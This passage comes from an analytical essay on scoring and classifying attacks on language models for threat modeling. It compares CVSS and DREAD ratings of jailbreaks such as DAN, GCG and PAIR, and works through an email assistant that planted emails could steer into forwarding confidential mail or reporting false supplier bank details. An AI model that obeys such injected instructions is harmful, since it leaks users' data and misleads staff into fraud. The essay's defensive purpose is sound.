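The method probably explains part of this uniformity. The attacks came mostly from research papers, which usually include a proof of concept. Averaging three scores also pulls extreme ratings toward the middle. More importantly, CVSS rates a flaw in a particular product, but an attack's name doesn't specify what the target system can do.

CVSS distinguished direct from indirect prompt injection, but not through the attack vector. An early direct attack scored 7.5 and an early indirect one scored 5.9. Both had the attack vector "network", since a typed prompt and a planted document can both arrive over the internet. Anyone who used the vector to record how an attack was delivered would miss the difference. The indirect attack had a lower exploitability score, 1.6 instead of 3.9, because it was rated more complex and needed action by another user.

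Attack complexity varied more than the other CVSS factors and comes closest to measuring the attacker's effort. GCG and PAIR are both optimized attacks, but GCG was rated "high" and PAIR was rated "low", the same as the hand-written DAN persona. Complexity can't replace execution mode, but it may be more useful to a company that wants to know how many people could carry out an attack.

The ratings for automation are harder to understand. DAN is rated as automatable, but a jailbreak that uses projected gradient descent, a computer search, is not. This might make sense if the rating were about using an attack, because a script can send DAN to any chatbot. Mansour Bahar and Wazan define the factor only as whether automation is possible, so a scorer could take it to mean either finding an attack or using it.

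Their data also cast doubt on the scorers' consistency. Under CVSS, PAIR had a low impact on confidentiality and a high impact on integrity. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, which multiplies likelihood by impact, it scored 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. To check the method, the researchers had the models rate nine known software flaws. The models completely matched the official CVSS ratings for seven flaws but the SSVC ratings for only one.

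### What an average hides

Microsoft's DREAD system averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) applies DREAD to fifty attacks on language models in schools and universities. It identifies four as critical: token smuggling (splitting or encoding banned words), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. It rates the first three as low in complexity and multi-step jailbreaks as medium.

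Easy attacks have an advantage in this system. In the version that Zahid and colleagues used, reproducibility depends on the number of steps and the knowledge of the model an attack requires, and exploitability depends on the attacker's skill. The attacker's effort therefore affects two of the five scores, while damage has only one. Consider two invented attacks:

| | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
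|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and very harmful | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Easier and mostly harmless | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A university might respond to the easier attack by training staff to recognize it, and to the harmful one by restricting the system's access to student records. The separate scores, unlike the average, give it a reason to treat the attacks differently. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which experts rate each flaw separately for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility.

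Effort is also hard to rate consistently. Zahid and colleagues rate the DAN jailbreak as medium in complexity because writing such a prompt takes creativity, but copying one from a website takes none. Their text and table give different complexity levels for three attacks on the training process. They acknowledge that their DREAD scores are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones.

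Recording discovery and use separately would remove some of these ambiguities, but it wouldn't help an analyst who has only a payload from a log. Threat modelers don't have to work out who wrote a particular attack, because they choose which attackers to prepare for. They can specify one who tests drafts on a private copy of the system. Unreliable labels are therefore a bigger problem for incident statistics than for threat models.

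### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarizes incoming email and can send messages on their behalf. The security team starts with a mixed list of attacks like those in published taxonomies:

| Entry | Likelihood | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreak | High: anyone on the staff can type one | Refusal training |
| Prompt injection | High: anyone can send an email | Filter for instructions in emails |
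| Optimization-based attack | Low: needs expertise and computing power | Perplexity filter |
| Multi-turn attack | Medium: needs patience | Conversation monitor |

An outsider might use a search program to refine an email that tells an AI assistant to forward confidential messages. This attack fits both "prompt injection" and "optimization-based attack", which have different likelihoods and controls in a threat model. If a security team files it under prompt injection, they may test their filter only on stored examples that nobody has tuned to get past it. If they file it under optimization-based attacks, they may dismiss it as unlikely and rely on a perplexity filter, which would probably miss a readable email.

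With separate entries, the list looks like this:

| Objective | Technique | Route | Execution mode | What the attacker needs | Controls to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal email | Planted instruction | Indirect | Manual: one untested email | An email address | Instruction filter; approval before the assistant writes to a new address |
| Steal email | Planted instruction | Indirect | Scripted: hundreds of variations | An email address and a simple program | The same, plus alerts for many similar emails |
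| Steal email | Planted instruction | Indirect | Optimized in discovery; one email in use | Access to the same kind of assistant for testing | Approval for new addresses; a filter tested against attackers who adapt |
| Forbidden content | Role-play | Direct | Manual | A staff account | Refusal training; output filter |

The likelihood of a refined injection now depends on whether outsiders can get the same assistant, which the company can investigate. If the vendor sells it to anyone, an attacker can buy an account and test drafts there. The vendor might notice thousands of failed attempts, but the company would receive only one email. Limits on repeated attempts therefore need to come from the vendor, and the company shouldn't count its own limits as protection against this attacker.

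The conversation monitor also matters less, because an outsider who sends a single email has no conversation with the assistant. That would change if the assistant answered emails by itself, since the outsider could then adjust each message based on the assistant's replies.

Some invented numbers show how this could affect a decision. Suppose the company receives 100 untested injections a month, each with a 5% chance of success, and one refined injection with a 60% chance. The team can afford either an instruction filter or an approval step. The filter stops 90% of the untested attacks that would have succeeded but only 10% of the refined ones, because the attacker has practiced against a similar filter. The approval step stops 90% of both, assuming that staff read what they approve. The expected number of successful attacks per month is:

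| Control | Untested injections | Refined injections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.60 | 5.60 |
| Instruction filter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Approval step | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

A team that measured both controls only on untested injections would think them equally good and might choose the filter because it interrupts staff less. With a separate entry for refined injections, the approval step looks almost twice as good. This difference almost disappears if refined injections are very rare. For example, both totals would be close to 0.50 if there were one every hundred months. Recording the mode changes the decision only if skilled attackers are common enough, or the stolen email valuable enough, to affect the total.

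Scoring this system also makes CVSS more informative. If the assistant reads new email automatically and the team rates the attack's complexity as low, the planted email has an exploitability score of 3.9. A prompt that an employee types scores 2.8, because the attacker needs a staff account. This reverses the order of the two published injections that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored. If the assistant reads an email only when someone asks for a summary, the planted email also scores 2.8. These scores stay the same whether a person or a program wrote the attack, unless the team decides that this affects the attack's complexity.

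### Starting from permissions

Some security specialists would start with what the assistant is allowed to do, in line with David C's advice to limit the damage from prompt injection. On this view, the team should assume that some planted instruction will eventually work, whatever its wording and whoever wrote it, and ask what the assistant could do next. In the email example, the danger comes from combining access to private messages, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages.

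A team that reasoned this way would probably have chosen the approval step without recording either technique or execution mode, which is a serious objection to the claim that separating the two affects decisions. In the email example, the choice depends mostly on route and permissions, and a mixed list with a clear entry for "untrusted email causes the assistant to send data" might have been enough.

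Limiting permissions isn't always enough, though. Salespeople who write to new customers all day might find an approval step intolerable or start approving everything. The company would then have to rely partly on a filter and estimate how often attacks get past it, which depends on both the technique and the attacker's opportunities to practice. Some attacks can also cause harm even if the assistant has no permission to send anything. A planted instruction could make the assistant tell an employee that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the employee might then send the payment to the new account.
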